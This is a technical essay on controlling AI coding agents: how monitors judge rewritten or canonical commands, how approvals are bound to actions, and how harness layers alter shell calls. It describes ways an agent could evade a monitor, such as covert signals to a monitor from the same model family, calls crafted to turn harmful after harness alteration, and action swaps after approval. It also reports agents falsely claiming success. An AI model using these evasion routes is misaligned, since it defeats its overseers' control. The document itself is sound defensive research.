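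The guarantee doesn't protect against a danger that the checker misses in both the original and the rewrite. AgentTrust allows a command by default if no rule matches it in any form, so such a command still runs. Keeping the stricter verdict also combines the false alarms from both readings. If a checker wrongly blocks 2% of harmless commands when it reads the originals and 3% when it reads the copies, it will wrongly block between 3% and 5% when it reads both. Because the verdict depends partly on the original text, two spellings of the same command can still get different verdicts, as in a false split.

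The rule conflicts more directly with the goal of removing covert signals. If the monitor is a language model and reads both texts together, it sees any signal in the agent's wording, so rewriting no longer protects against collusion.

Two separate instances of the monitor would be safer. One would read only the original and the other only the copy, and the stricter verdict would apply. A signal that means "approve" could make the first instance lenient, but it wouldn't reach the second. However, a false merge could hide a harmful action from the second instance. For example, an agent could send `sed -i 5q log.txt` with a signal in the wording. The first instance would approve it because of the signal, and the second because the copy hid the `-i`. So this arrangement protects against a covert signal or a false merge, but not against an agent that uses both. Developers would also have to keep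 the first instance's explanations away from the second, since those explanations could pass on the signal.

The language models in AgentTrust and CARE both read the original command, so a signal's effect depends on how much control the model has over the decision. AgentTrust's model can only make the result stricter, so a signal could stop it from raising an alarm but couldn't cancel one raised by the fixed rules. CARE's model decides borderline cases, where a signal could turn a block into an approval.

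### Fixed rules for the original, a language model for the copy

Splitting the checks differently might keep most of the benefits. A checker with fixed rules would read the emitted call, a language model would read only the monitor's copy, and the stricter verdict would apply. This is an inference from the designs of AgentTrust and CARE, and neither Yang nor Liu and colleagues propose it.

The arrangement relies on fixed rules being unable to collude. The rules could send an action to a person if it contains a feature that the rewriter is known to handle badly, such as `eval`, duplicate JSON keys or a `//go:generate` comment, so they wouldn't have to detect every danger.

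The results for CARE's fixed rules alone give some idea of how much such rules interfere with harmless work. On the 300 harmless tasks, they denied seven commands, and the agent completed 1.33 percentage points fewer tasks than with the full system. With up to five turns per task, the difference was one point. These losses are small, but the rules also blocked 13.2% of the safe commands in the test of disguised commands, so they could interfere much more with agents that do unusual work. Rules that covered only the rewriter's known weaknesses would probably block less.

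Developers would also have to send the rules' results from the original text only to the part of the system that combines the verdicts, not to the language model. If the model receives scores or rule names, as CARE's does, an agent could signal to it by choosing a spelling that triggers a particular harmless warning.

The language model is still needed to catch dangers that no rule covers. In CARE's `trap` example, no rule in the pattern layer matched, but the model recognised the command as an attempt to leave something behind that would run later. Rewriting had not changed this command, so a model that read only the copy would have seen the same text. However, one folder name in the command was the catalogue number of an attack technique. This may have helped the model, and a real attacker would leave the number out.

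An action could still get through if the rules didn't recognise it and the copy misdescribed it. This is less likely when the copy is a canonical argument vector, which keeps every option, than when it is a summary such as "takes the first five lines of log.txt".

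## Making sure that the approved action is the one that runs

Even when nobody rewords an agent's action, the monitor may judge the emitted call correctly while the computer runs a different action. Several pieces of software handle the call before it reaches the program that carries it out, and each can change it. The files that the action depends on can also change after the monitor approves it.

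Suppose an agent on a Windows computer uses Bash to save the name of a folder in a JSON file:

```
echo '"C:\\temp"' > folder.json
```

JSON writes one backslash as two, so a program that reads this file gets the folder `C:\temp`. If other software merges the two backslashes before Bash reads the command, the file will contain `"C:\temp"` instead. In JSON, `\t` stands for a tab, so the program gets `C:`, a tab and `emp`. The `echo` command succeeds in both cases, so neither the agent nor the monitor gets any sign that the file is wrong.

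### Five hops from the call to the program

A harness is the program that runs an agent, such as Claude Code or Codex. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, traced what happens to a shell command after the agent has written it. They describe five hops. At each one, one piece of software writes out the call and another reads it:

1. **Tool serialization.** The harness turns the call's parameters into text.
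2. **Host wrapper.** The harness places that text inside a longer command that starts a shell.
3. **Shell parse.** The shell turns the text into commands and arguments.
4. **Process interface.** The shell starts a program and passes the arguments to it.
5. **Target parser.** The program interprets its arguments.

Any hop can alter the action. For example, one hop may remove quotation marks that the next program needs, so `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)`. JavaScript then looks for a variable called `test` instead of printing the word. Other hops cut off long text, replace part of it with the value of a variable, or split one argument into two.

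Yang and colleagues say a call has intent-execution correspondence if every hop receives the action that the emitted call denotes under the tool's stated rules. They use "intent" to mean only what the agent wrote. If the agent writes a command that deletes the wrong file and the computer deletes that file, the call still has this property. The definition therefore separates the agent's mistakes from changes made on the way to the program.

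The property is hard to measure because thousands of recorded commands can't safely be run again. The researchers instead start the shell as the harness would, but replace the program that would carry out the command with a "witness" that only records what it receives. For Bash, the witness is a file that Bash loads before executing anything. For other programs, it is a stand-in that records the argument vector.

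The receiver's own parser then checks whether the action has changed, because different texts can mean the same thing. For instance, Bash reads `"a\\b"` and `"a\b"` as the same word. In a test on 115 pairs of sent and received text, the parser's results matched human annotators' judgments every time, while a plain text comparison wrongly reported a change in 15 of the 35 pairs that had the same effect.

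### How often calls change

The main data come from 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made for six developers at one company over 11 weeks. All of them worked on Windows, using Git Bash or Windows PowerShell 5.1. Yang and colleagues concentrated on 11,982 "exposed" calls, which they selected by their text:

- A Bash call is exposed if it contains a pair of backslashes, a heredoc (a block of text written inside the command) or at least 1,000 characters.
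- A PowerShell call is exposed if it starts a separate program with at least one fixed argument that is empty or contains a double quotation mark, a backslash or a space.

Of these calls, 1,199 (10.0%) changed on the way. That is about 2.5% of all the calls, since the researchers found no changes outside the exposed set. The rate varied widely between settings:

| Calls | Changed |
|---|---|
| Exposed Bash calls by Claude Code on Windows | 902 of 7,491 (12.0%) |
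| Exposed PowerShell calls by Claude Code and Codex on Windows | 297 of 4,491 (6.6%) |
| Exposed calls from two outside developers on Windows | 7 of 657 (1.1%) |
| Calls from nine developers on Linux | 0 of 4,012 |
| Codex calls from the outside developers on Linux | 0 of 161,214 |

Most of the changes to Bash calls were merged backslashes, as in the `folder.json` example. Of 663 such calls that ran, 535 (80.7%) carried out the wrong action without reporting an error. Very long commands were also cut off, but this was easier to notice because all 11 that ran failed with an error.

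Those errors were misleading, though. Of 426 failures with a Bash or Python parse error, the researchers attributed 306 to the path between the agent and the program, yet the harness returned errors indicating that the agent's own text was faulty. The agent got 162 of these calls to work by retrying. For the other 144, it either retried without success or did not retry.

The Windows figures probably don't generalize far. They come from one company's developers, and the outside developers' exposed calls changed about a tenth as often. But the 10% may be too low for the company itself. The researchers replayed each call with the shortest wrapper the harness produces, and 231 of the 306 misleading errors occurred only with a longer one.

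The Linux results are much more reassuring. Every command arrived as written when a harness passed it whole to a non-interactive Bash as a single argument. The platforms differ partly because Linux starts a program with a list of separate arguments, whereas Windows passes one string that the program has to split up again.

Some harnesses still change commands on Linux. Terminus-2 types them into an interactive Bash, where a tab triggers automatic completion and an exclamation mark inside double quotation marks can refer to an earlier command. In public test runs, 245 batches of keystrokes contained one of these characters where it could cause trouble, and 186 of those batches changed. Aider asks its model for Bash commands but runs them with `/bin/sh`, which may be dash, so differences like the one with `[[` can affect them.

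These counts are of changed actions, and many of the changes may have been harmless. They also come from ordinary work, in which no agent was trying to deceive anyone. An agent that knew how its harness alters text could in principle write a call that looks safe to the monitor but becomes harmful when the harness alters it. Rewriting the monitor's copy would not help, because a rewriter that starts from the emitted call describes what the call would do unaltered.

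### Delivering the call unchanged or refusing it

Yang and colleagues' remedy is a tool called INTACT, which sends the call through a channel that the faulty hop doesn't parse. For the `folder.json` command, it would save the command in a file and tell Bash to load that file. The wrapper then handles only the file's name, so it has no backslashes to merge. The more obvious repair, adding quotation marks or backslashes to replace those that a hop removes, often just moves the problem to the next parser.

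Other channels include standard input and an encoded argument that the wrapper passes on untouched. If a program's arguments must be passed as plain text, INTACT adds exactly the escapes that the receiver will remove. Some calls can't be passed at all. For example, the Windows shell `cmd.exe` stops reading a command at its first line break, so INTACT rejects multi-line commands there and reports the reason.

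The researchers tested INTACT on IEC-Bench, a set of tasks based on the changes they had seen in real use. Many tasks come in pairs that differ in a single piece of text, which causes a change in one version but not the other. For 173 failures in which a call had changed, the researchers replayed the agent's recorded actions with only the faulty hops repaired, and the task succeeded in 137 cases (79.2%). The same repair fixed none of 187 failures without a changed call, which is good evidence that it corrects only the path a call takes.

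A fault at one hop can hide a fault at another. When a launch had faults at both the wrapper and the process interface, repairing only the wrapper recovered 31 of 69 tasks, repairing only the process interface recovered none, and repairing both recovered all 69. A developer who tests only one hop may therefore conclude that calls arrive intact when a later hop still changes them.

Across the main tests, agents used 2.4 times as many tokens per passed task without INTACT as with it, and 12.3 times as many for one combination of launch and task. These figures overstate the difference in token use for ordinary work because the researchers built IEC-Bench around known problems. In the company's sessions, a call that succeeded after failures caused by the path used 3.9 times as many tokens as a clean request, but few calls had this problem.

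Agents often failed to notice that anything had gone wrong. In one task, 13 models all wrote a correct `git commit` command with quotation marks in the message. Only 1 of 39 runs produced a commit with the intended message, and in 19 runs the agent claimed success anyway. Showing two models both the text they had sent and the text that had arrived did not significantly improve their results.

INTACT took a median of 4 milliseconds per call in Claude Code. It changes how the call is sent, but the harness's permission rules still apply to the original call. A monitor should also judge the original call, since some of INTACT's channels encode the command in base64, which is hard to read.

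### Changes between the verdict and the launch

Suppose the monitor reads the script `clean.py`, finds it harmless and approves `python3 clean.py`. If another program changes the script before Python opens it, the agent's command runs exactly as written but executes code the monitor never saw. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The change might come from a software update, another agent, or a background program that the same agent started earlier.

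In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied a related problem in which the agent itself does the checking. For example, an agent might look up Dana's email address and then send her the invoice, assuming the address is still correct. They took 66 tasks from an existing test of agents in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and judged that 56 included a step that relied on earlier information that could have gone out of date.

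They then tried three defences with GPT-4o. The first rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later, which reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The second looks for risky pairs of tool calls, but it caught only 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. The third combines the two calls in a risky pair into one tool, so that the agent has no reasoning step between them.

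With all three together, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a difference of about three, too few to rule out chance. It is also unclear how the 12% fits with the 55 vulnerable plans. The effect on timing was much clearer. The average gap between the two calls shrank from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds, which leaves far less time for a change to happen between them.

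If calls were combined, a monitor would have to approve both steps before either runs, so it would have to decide whether to allow the email without seeing the address that the agent finds.

There is little other research on this. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and put only two in this category.

### Binding a verdict step by step

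A developer can't stop everything on a computer from changing while the monitor reviews an action. But just before starting the action, the application can check that nothing relevant has changed. Binding serves this purpose by making a verdict valid only for one exactly specified action.

Suppose the agent wants to run `python3 clean.py "old notes.txt"`. The text alone leaves out much of what determines the result, so the application first builds a full description:

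```
{"argv": ["python3", "clean.py", "old notes.txt"],
 "cwd": "/home/sam/project",
 "env": {"DRY_RUN": "1"},
 "executable": "/usr/bin/python3",
 "script": {"path": "/home/sam/project/clean.py",
            "sha256": "3b7e..."}}
```

Here `argv` is the argument vector and `cwd` is the working directory. The `env` field holds the environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits when it starts. If `DRY_RUN` is 1, the script only lists the files it would delete. Otherwise, it deletes them. The last field contains a hash of the script's contents.

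Call this description *d*. The application then takes these steps:

1. It produces the monitor's copy from *d*, not from anything else the agent has written. The copy then can't show a different script or folder from the one in the description.
2. It writes *d* in canonical JSON and computes its hash, *H(d)*. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a different description with the same hash.
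3. It stores the monitor's verdict together with *H(d)* and an expiry time.
4. Immediately before the launch, it builds the description again from the current state of the computer. Call the new one *d′*.
5. If *H(d′)* equals *H(d)*, the verdict is "allow", and the approval is unexpired and unused, it marks the approval as used and starts the program. Otherwise it refuses.

If someone edits `clean.py` in the meantime, its hash changes, and so does the hash of the whole description. The description's hash also changes if `DRY_RUN` is removed or the working directory changes.

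The application has to hash the full description, not the monitor's copy. If the monitor's copy replaces numbers with placeholders, `chmod 0600 keys.txt` and `chmod 0777 keys.txt` become identical. If the approval were tied to that copy, permission to make the file private would also allow the agent to open it to everyone. A false merge could then both mislead the monitor and let the agent swap one action for the other after the verdict.

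The hash comparison can't detect changes made after it. If the application compares the hashes and then sends the command through a wrapper that merges backslashes, the hashes match but the wrong action runs. The safest method is to start the program directly with the stored argument vector. A command with pipes or redirections needs a shell, so the application has to deliver the command text to the shell through a channel like INTACT's.

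A tiny gap remains between the last comparison and the moment Python reads the script. The application could close it by running a private copy of the script that the agent can't edit. But some scripts look for other files in their own folder, and those scripts would stop working if they ran from a different one.

### Exact calls and equivalent calls

Existing systems differ in what an approval covers. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language with a monitor whose core is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. It binds approvals very strictly. A reviewer can issue a permit for one exact call, and the permit records the operation, the arguments and the identity of each stored value the call uses.

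In one example, an agent summarizes a private report and asks to email the summary to Alice. If the agent edits the summary after the reviewer has approved it, the permit no longer applies. The permit also doesn't apply if the agent regenerates the summary word for word, because the new summary is a separate stored value. Stored values can't change, so the email tool receives the same text that the reviewer approved.

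Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues prove that every protected call the system starts has passed the system's other rules and used up a matching permit issued earlier in the same task. Each permit covers at most one call, even if the tool fails. To prove this, they check every step that can change the set of permits. Issuing a permit only adds a new one, using a permit moves it to a list of spent permits, and no step moves it back.

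The theorem holds only under certain assumptions:

- Only trusted code issues permits.
- Every protected call goes through the monitor.
- The system handles one call at a time.
- The Python code around the core passes on exactly the operation and arguments that the core checked.

Yang and colleagues' results show why the last assumption needs testing. If a later hop changes the arguments, the tool does something other than what was approved, even though the proof about the core is still correct.

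*CAVA* (Wang, 2026) binds approvals to the meaning of an action instead of its exact text. It reduces an action to a few fields, including the program, the operation, the systems affected, the target and whether the action is reversible. It then hashes selected fields to produce the action's fingerprint. In one of Wang's examples, `git push origin main` has the same fingerprint on its own as inside `bash -c`, so an approval for one covers the other.

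This avoids asking for a second approval when an agent only changes its notation. It also makes approvals comparable across tools, since a push through a shell and a push through a structured tool call can have the same fingerprint. The risk is that two actions may differ in a detail that no field records. For the email to Dana, the fields might contain the operation and the recipient but not the sum, in which case an approval for 1,250 euros would also cover 12,500 euros.

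Wang tested CAVA on 384 versions of 96 actions and reports perfect scores on all nine measures, including whether approvals stayed with the right action. But Wang also wrote the test cases, and only eight checks dealt with approvals that no longer matched. The comparison systems were simple, such as one that looked only at the first words of a command. Wang describes the results as evidence about these cases, not about every system a company might use.

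For an action that runs verbatim, Agenra's strictness seems the better default, because an unnecessary refusal leads to another review, while a fingerprint that omits an important detail lets an unreviewed action run.

### How much of the computer to include

Agenra's permits work best when the arguments contain everything that matters, as they do for an email. Shell commands depend much more on the environment they run in. OpenClaw lets agents run commands on their users' own computers, and its *Exec approvals* describes a binding designed for shell commands.

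For commands that run on a separate device, OpenClaw prepares a plan before it asks for approval. An approval covers the exact argument vector, the working directory and, where these apply, the environment and the program's location. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to include the script file in the approval, and it refuses to run the command if that file has since changed. According to an earlier version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the person sees the command with its arguments, the working directory, the agent's identifier, the full path of the program, and details of the computer and its policy.

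After approval, the software runs the stored plan and ignores later edits. It rejects the request as a mismatch if the caller has since changed the command, working directory, agent or session. Advisories in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, show that this protection was incomplete in some 2026 versions, where the command the software analysed could differ from the one that ran. The developers have since fixed this.

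The documentation calls the binding of script files "best-effort" because it covers only one local file, and a Python script often loads others. If `clean.py` loads `helper.py`, and someone changes `helper.py` after the approval, `clean.py` still matches the approved version. OpenClaw refuses a command when it can't identify exactly one file for an interpreter to run. This rules out code written directly on the command line, scripts defined in a package's settings and commands that involve several files. Users who need these have to run them in a sandbox or give the agent broader permission in advance.

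Adding more files to the description would catch more changes, but it would also cause more needless refusals. If the description of `head -n 5 log.txt` included the contents of the log, the command might never run on a busy server, because a new line could arrive before every launch. The contents matter more for `rm log.txt`, because the new lines it would delete might be the only record of something important. A developer has to decide for each kind of action which changes should cancel an approval.

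For some actions, no description can cover everything that affects the outcome. A command that downloads a script and runs it depends on what the server sends at that moment. The application could download the script first, show it to the monitor and then run the saved file, so that it has a known file to hash. But if an agent books a flight or pays a bill, the outcome depends on another company's computers, whose state can change right up until the action runs.

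The table compares what the three systems cover:

| | Agenra | CAVA | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approval covers | The operation, its arguments and the identity of stored values | Selected fields, such as the program, operation and target | The argument vector, working directory and, where they apply, environment, program location and one script |
| If the agent rewords the call | It needs a new approval | The old approval still fits if the fields are the same | It needs a new approval |
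| Main gaps | Files and settings outside the arguments | Details that no field records | Other files that a script loads, and changes to the program itself |

### Using an approval once

If a permit could be used more than once, an agent could repeat an approved action. A second, identical email to Dana would have the same hash, so it would match the permit and she would receive two requests for payment. To prevent this, Agenra marks a permit as used before it starts the tool. If the mail server then fails, the agent needs a new permit, even though Dana may have received nothing. This is inconvenient but sensible, because a failed call may still have had an effect. The server could have sent the email and lost the connection before confirming it.

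In OpenClaw, a user can approve a command with "allow once", which runs it once, or "always allow", which also adds an entry to a list of trusted commands. By default, the list matches programs by name or location, so an entry can cover far more than the command the user saw unless it also restricts the arguments. It is better to treat these entries as rules that a person has written than as verdicts on an action.

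Approvals should also expire. OpenClaw gives people 30 minutes to answer a request by default, and a lot can change on a computer in that time. A language-model monitor usually answers within seconds, so its approvals could expire much sooner. Wang proposes a similar limit for part of the system built on top of CAVA, where an approval lapses if the time runs out or if the target, policy, agent or session changes.

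### When the monitor has misread its copy

Binding deals with changes to an action after the monitor has judged it, but not with mistakes in the judgement. If a monitor approves `sed -i 5q log.txt` because its copy hid the `-i`, the application confirms that the command hasn't changed and runs it exactly as written, once, in the right folder, and the log is still cut short.

Producing the copy from the full description doesn't prevent this either. The copy and the launch then start from the same facts, but the rewriter can still misdescribe those facts. Agenra's theorem has the same limit, because the system checks that a reviewer issued a permit but not that the reviewer judged the call correctly.

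A covert signal can also work when the binding is perfect. If the agent's wording leads a monitor from the same model family to approve a harmful command, the application binds and runs that command.

The stored description does make such mistakes easier to find afterwards. If the application keeps it with the monitor's copy and the verdict, a person can compare the three and see whether the rewriter left something out or the monitor missed something in its copy.

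## Running a standard form produced by fixed rules

Binding doesn't help when the monitor's copy misdescribes an action, because the application then runs something the monitor never read. Running the copy itself ensures that the monitor has read what runs. Suppose a rewriter wrongly drops the `-i` from `sed -i 5q log.txt`, and the monitor approves `sed 5q log.txt`. If the computer runs the approved text instead of the emitted call, it prints five lines and leaves the log unchanged, though the agent's task may fail.

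Fixed rules turn the emitted call *a* into a canonical form *r(a)*, which is both what the monitor judges and what the computer runs. A mistake in the rules therefore tends to reduce task success rather than safety. It could still turn a harmless command into a harmful one, but the monitor would see the harmful version.

Running the copy also limits what the rules can remove. A monitor can read `mkdir /tmp/run-N1` or a summary in ordinary language, but the computer needs a real command with real file names, addresses and amounts, so any covert signal in those values stays. Names that nothing else depends on are an exception. The application could pick the scratch folder's name itself, run `mkdir /tmp/run-1` and tell the agent the name. This would remove all 13.3 bits that the agent's choice of number could carry.

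### The rule from XML signatures

The designers of signed documents faced the same choice. XML is a text format for structured data, and a digital signature lets a reader check that nobody has changed a document since its author signed it. The same XML document can be written in many ways, so programs usually convert it to a canonical form before signing. The 2013 version of the web standards body W3C's XML Signature standard also allows other transforms, such as one that leaves out the parts of a form that users still have to fill in. The signature then covers the transformed document, much as a monitor's verdict covers *r(a)*.

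When a signature covers transformed data, W3C advises anyone who relies on it to use that data rather than the original. In its example, the transform changes lower-case letters to capitals. An attacker can change the case of a letter in the original without invalidating the signature, because the transformed version stays the same. But a program that reads the original may then select a different part of the document.

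The same thing could happen with a file name, because on Linux `Notes.txt` and `notes.txt` can be different files. If a rewriter changes capitals to lower case, the monitor reads `rm notes.txt` while the computer deletes `Notes.txt`. Running the rewritten command would at least delete the file the monitor read about, but it would still be the wrong file for the task, so a better rewriter would leave the capitals alone. W3C similarly recommends keeping character normalization out of the transforms, and says that if it happens anyway, the application should always use the normalized form.

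W3C also points out that a signature doesn't protect anything the transforms discarded. If a rewriter drops an unknown field from an email call, the application must not pass that field to the email tool by another route. Outside material that affects the result should be signed too. W3C's example is a style sheet, a separate file that controls how a document looks. Similarly, an agent's command might contain the word `production`, which a table elsewhere maps to a server address. The binding has to cover that table as well, or someone could redirect an approved action by editing it.

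### Rewriting traffic for the detector and the recipient

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, applied the same idea to network traffic. An attacker can send parts of a message twice with different data, so that an intrusion detector can't tell which version the recipient will keep. Their method deals with this attack, as active mapping does. In one of their examples, the parts could spell `root` or `nice`, among other words. The number of possible messages multiplies with each ambiguous packet, so the detector can't easily follow them all.

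Their traffic normalizer rewrites packets on their way into the network, before they reach the detector or the recipient. When a second version of some data disagrees with the first, the normalizer replaces it with the first. In the example, both the detector and the recipient then read `noct`, which is nonsense, but the original packets already conflicted, so there was no correct message to preserve.

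An email call with two `to` fields contradicts itself in a similar way. If the rewriter kept one address and the tool ran the rewritten call, the monitor would at least see the same recipient the tool used. Refusing the call is still better, because the application can then ask the agent which address it meant.

Most traffic doesn't contradict itself, and rewriting it can break things that worked. Handley and colleagues checked the protocols field by field and found more than 70 possible normalizations. Some are harmless. For example, according to *Network Intrusion Detection*, changing the padding in a packet's header doesn't affect the packet's meaning because receivers ignore the padding.

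Changing the time-to-live counter, which limits how many network devices a packet can pass through, is more of a problem. When the counter is low, the detector can't tell whether the packet will reach its destination. The normalizer can raise the counter, but that breaks `traceroute`, a diagnostic tool that sends packets with low counters to find out which route they take. Handley and colleagues leave such decisions to each site. They also warn that people often underrate the long-term value of leaving a protocol's behaviour intact.

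Speed was less of an obstacle. Handley and colleagues' program, `norm`, handled 100,000 packets a second when copying them from one part of a computer's memory to another. They inferred from this that a version inside the operating system could keep up with a connection carrying 100 megabits a second in each direction. An agent takes far fewer actions than a network carries packets, so a command rewriter has more time for each one.

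Memory caused more trouble, because a normalizer has to store information about earlier packets to detect contradictions, and an attacker can try to fill that memory. Since all traffic passes through it, an overloaded normalizer can fail closed by blocking traffic, but an attacker could use that to cut off legitimate connections. Restarts are also a weak point. An earlier system, the TCP scrubber, would end every open connection after a restart because it had no record of those connections beginning.

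A rewriter that keeps track of an agent's shell variables could have the same problem. If it restarted, it would no longer have the value of `$DIR`, so it should either restart the agent's shell too or refuse commands that use the lost values.

### What Faramesh runs

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, presents a system that checks an agent's actions in canonical form before a tool carries them out. Faramesh reduces each action to a few fields, including the operation, the resource it affects, its parameters and the possible scale of its effects. It then permits the action, denies it, or defers it until something changes, such as a person giving approval. If *A* is the canonical action, *P* the policies and *S* the state of the system, Fatmi defines execution like this:

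```
Exec(A)  if and only if  B(A, P, S) = PERMIT
```

Here *B* is the function that makes the decision. Read literally, this means the tool runs the canonical action, and one step of the design does forward *A* to execution. But the rest of the design leaves open which version the tool runs. The tool has to check for a signed permit whose hash matches the action, and Fatmi says Faramesh itself does not pass along the action's data. A tool could therefore receive the agent's original call, reduce it to canonical form to check the hash, and then run the original.

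In one of Fatmi's examples, three versions of an email call get the same canonical form. The second only reorders the fields, but the third adds a space after the body text (`"ok "`) and an extra field called `meta`. The canonical form removes both. If the tool runs the canonical form, the recipient gets the text that the policies allowed, but if it runs the original, the space and the extra field reach the email tool even though no policy covered them.

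A rule that trims spaces is safe only for particular fields of particular tools. Losing a space rarely matters in an email, but it could make a file edit fail, because the old string has to match the file exactly. Trimming can also remove line breaks in Markdown, a common format for documentation, where two spaces at the end of a line create a line break.

Fatmi's other rules change more, treating `prod` as `production` and the service name `svc_billing` as `billing`. This makes policies easier to write, but a deployment tool might accept only the original names. The application would then have to translate the canonical form back into a call the tool accepts. That translation would happen after the verdict, so a mistake in it could again make the computer run something the monitor hadn't judged.

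Fatmi also requires all actions with the same effects to have the same canonical form. Developers can probably achieve this for a refund tool with a few fixed parameters. But Fatmi's test workload includes shell commands, and no algorithm can achieve it for all shell commands, because program equivalence is undecidable.

A false merge causes an additional problem in Faramesh, which by default runs each canonical action only once. In a test with a million duplicate requests, no action ran twice. This protects against paying an invoice twice, but if the rules merged two messages that the agent had good reason to send separately, the second would never be sent. An agent that runs the same tests after every edit would also need a policy that allows repeats.

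Faramesh took a median of 0.42 milliseconds to produce the canonical form and 2.24 milliseconds for the whole decision, on one Apple M1 computer. Fatmi deliberately leaves task success out of the evaluation, so the results don't show how often a tool would fail if it ran the canonical form.

### Rebuilding a command from its arguments

OpenClaw runs a rewritten command in some cases. A March 2026 advisory in OSV describes how its developers made the command it checks match the one it runs. OpenClaw now removes wrappers, works out which argument vector it will actually run, and compares that vector with the user's list of trusted commands. When the list allows a command automatically, OpenClaw rebuilds the shell command from the same vector and runs the result. It blocks wrappers that change the meaning of the command inside them, and it rejects unrecognised one-letter options for programs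 on its safe list. The advisory doesn't report how often these changes break legitimate commands.

A simple command is easy to rebuild. The rewriter parses `rm "old notes.txt"` into the arguments `rm` and `old notes.txt`, then puts single quotation marks around each argument that needs them. Single-quoted text can't contain an apostrophe, so the rewriter closes the quotation, adds an escaped apostrophe and opens a new quotation. For example, the file name `it's.txt` becomes `'it'\''s.txt'`.

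The difficulty is that some characters have to stay unquoted for the shell to act on them. The table shows what a careless rewriter could do to ordinary commands:

| Emitted call | Rebuilt command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `rm old*` | `rm 'old*'` | Looks for one file whose name is literally `old*` |
| `echo $HOME` | `echo '$HOME'` | Prints `$HOME` instead of the folder's path |
| `sort names.txt > sorted.txt` | `sort names.txt '>' sorted.txt` | Tries to read a file called `>` and never saves the sorted list |
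| `tar -cf backup.tar docs` | `tar -cf backup.tar /home/sam/project/docs` | Stores the files under a longer path in the archive |

The first three rewrites disable part of the shell's work. A better rewriter could do that work itself before the monitor's review. If `old notes.txt` and `old plan.txt` are the only matching files, it could replace `rm old*` with `rm 'old notes.txt' 'old plan.txt'`, so the monitor would see exactly which files the command deletes. The rewritten command would also be safer than the agent's own if another program created `old budget.txt` after the verdict, because only the original would delete that file.

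Even a correct path can change the result of a `tar` command. Resolving symbolic links is riskier. If a rewriter replaces a link in an `rm` command with its destination, the monitor's copy is only misleading, but running that copy deletes the destination instead of the link. Some steps are therefore acceptable for a copy that the monitor only reads but unsafe for one that the computer will run.

### Writing in a restricted language from the start

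Rewriting becomes less necessary if the agent can only write in a language that the application fully supports. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes this approach to protect agents from malicious instructions in emails, web pages and other data. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, one model writes a Python program that sets out the steps and tool calls. A second model processes the untrusted data but can't change the program's steps.

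CaMeL was designed for a different purpose, but a monitor could read the program its planning model writes before the interpreter runs the same text. The interpreter accepts only a restricted subset of Python. The text would not be canonical, because the planning model still chooses the variable names and the order of independent steps. But fixed rules could standardise those choices before the monitor reads the program and the interpreter runs it, and such rules would be easier to get right for a small language.

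In the updated version of *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. AgentDojo tests agents on office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The gap of seven percentage points doesn't measure the cost of the restricted language alone, because CaMeL differs from the undefended agent in at least three ways:

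- **The language.** The planning model has to express the task in the supported part of Python.
- **The separation.** The planning model doesn't read the untrusted data, so it can't easily plan for a request such as "do what Dana's email asks".
- **The security policies.** CaMeL tracks where data came from and can stop a tool call that would use or reveal it in a forbidden way.

A developer who only wanted the monitor to read the same text that the computer runs could leave out the separation and the policies. Researchers could measure how much the restricted language hinders an agent by comparing an ordinary agent with one that writes programs in that language but has no other defences.

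*Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the penalty for using CaMeL "comparatively modest" and suggests it will probably fall as models get better at planning and writing code. That seems plausible for the part that comes from the language, since better programmers make fewer mistakes. It is less clear for the part that comes from the policies, because a rule about where data may go applies however well the model writes the program.

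Even restricted Python may be too complicated. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that several of the language's features make a program hard to analyse before it runs. For example, a variable can hold different types of data at different times, and an error can send the program down a different path. The paper proposes replacing it with a purpose-built language that has simple conditions and limits how many times a loop can repeat.

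A program in such a language would always stop if its tools did. A checker that knew what the tools would return could therefore trace what the program would do from a given starting state. But if one of the tools were a shell, the program could pass it any command, and rewriting those commands would be as difficult as before. A simpler language would also let the agent express fewer tasks.

### Checks before the rewritten version runs

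Some rewriting mistakes are easy to detect automatically. One check is to rewrite the result a second time and confirm that nothing changes:

```
r(r(a)) = r(a)
```

If standardising a command a second time can change it, a component that does so just before launch could run a text the monitor never saw. For example, a rule that decodes web addresses would turn `a%2520b` into `a%20b` on the first pass, because `%25` stands for a percent sign, and into `a b` on the second, because `%20` stands for a space. Checking that a second pass changes nothing would catch this rule, but passing this check is little evidence that a rewrite is correct, since a rule that turned every command into `ls` would also pass.

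Comparing syntax trees is a stronger check. Black, a widely used Python formatter, does this by default. It parses the code before and after formatting and reports an error if the trees differ in a way that matters. It also formats the result again to confirm that the output doesn't change. Black deliberately ignores a few differences, such as some of the whitespace in docstrings, the descriptions of what functions do. Even this check depends on a person's judgement about which differences are harmless.

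A shell rewriter could compare trees after changing quotation marks or spacing. But when it removes a `bash -c` wrapper or replaces `old*` with file names, the tree is supposed to change. For those steps, developers could run both versions with a harmless program in place of the real one and compare the arguments it receives. This would catch the mistake with `rm 'old*'`, since the two versions would pass different arguments.

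If both trees come from a parser for the wrong shell, the check can succeed even though the command does something unexpected. Bash treats the `>` in `[[ draft > notes.txt ]]` as a string comparison, so a rewriter that uses Bash's parser would leave the command unchanged and find identical trees. If dash then ran the command, it would treat `>` as a redirection and empty `notes.txt`, even though the monitor had seen the exact text that ran. The canonical form should specify which shell will run the command, and the application should start that shell.

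The rewriter also has to fail closed when a call contains something its rules don't support. If the system instead showed the monitor the emitted call and ran it verbatim, an agent could get a covert signal to the monitor by adding an unsupported feature to its command. A person or a monitor from another model family would be a safer fallback.

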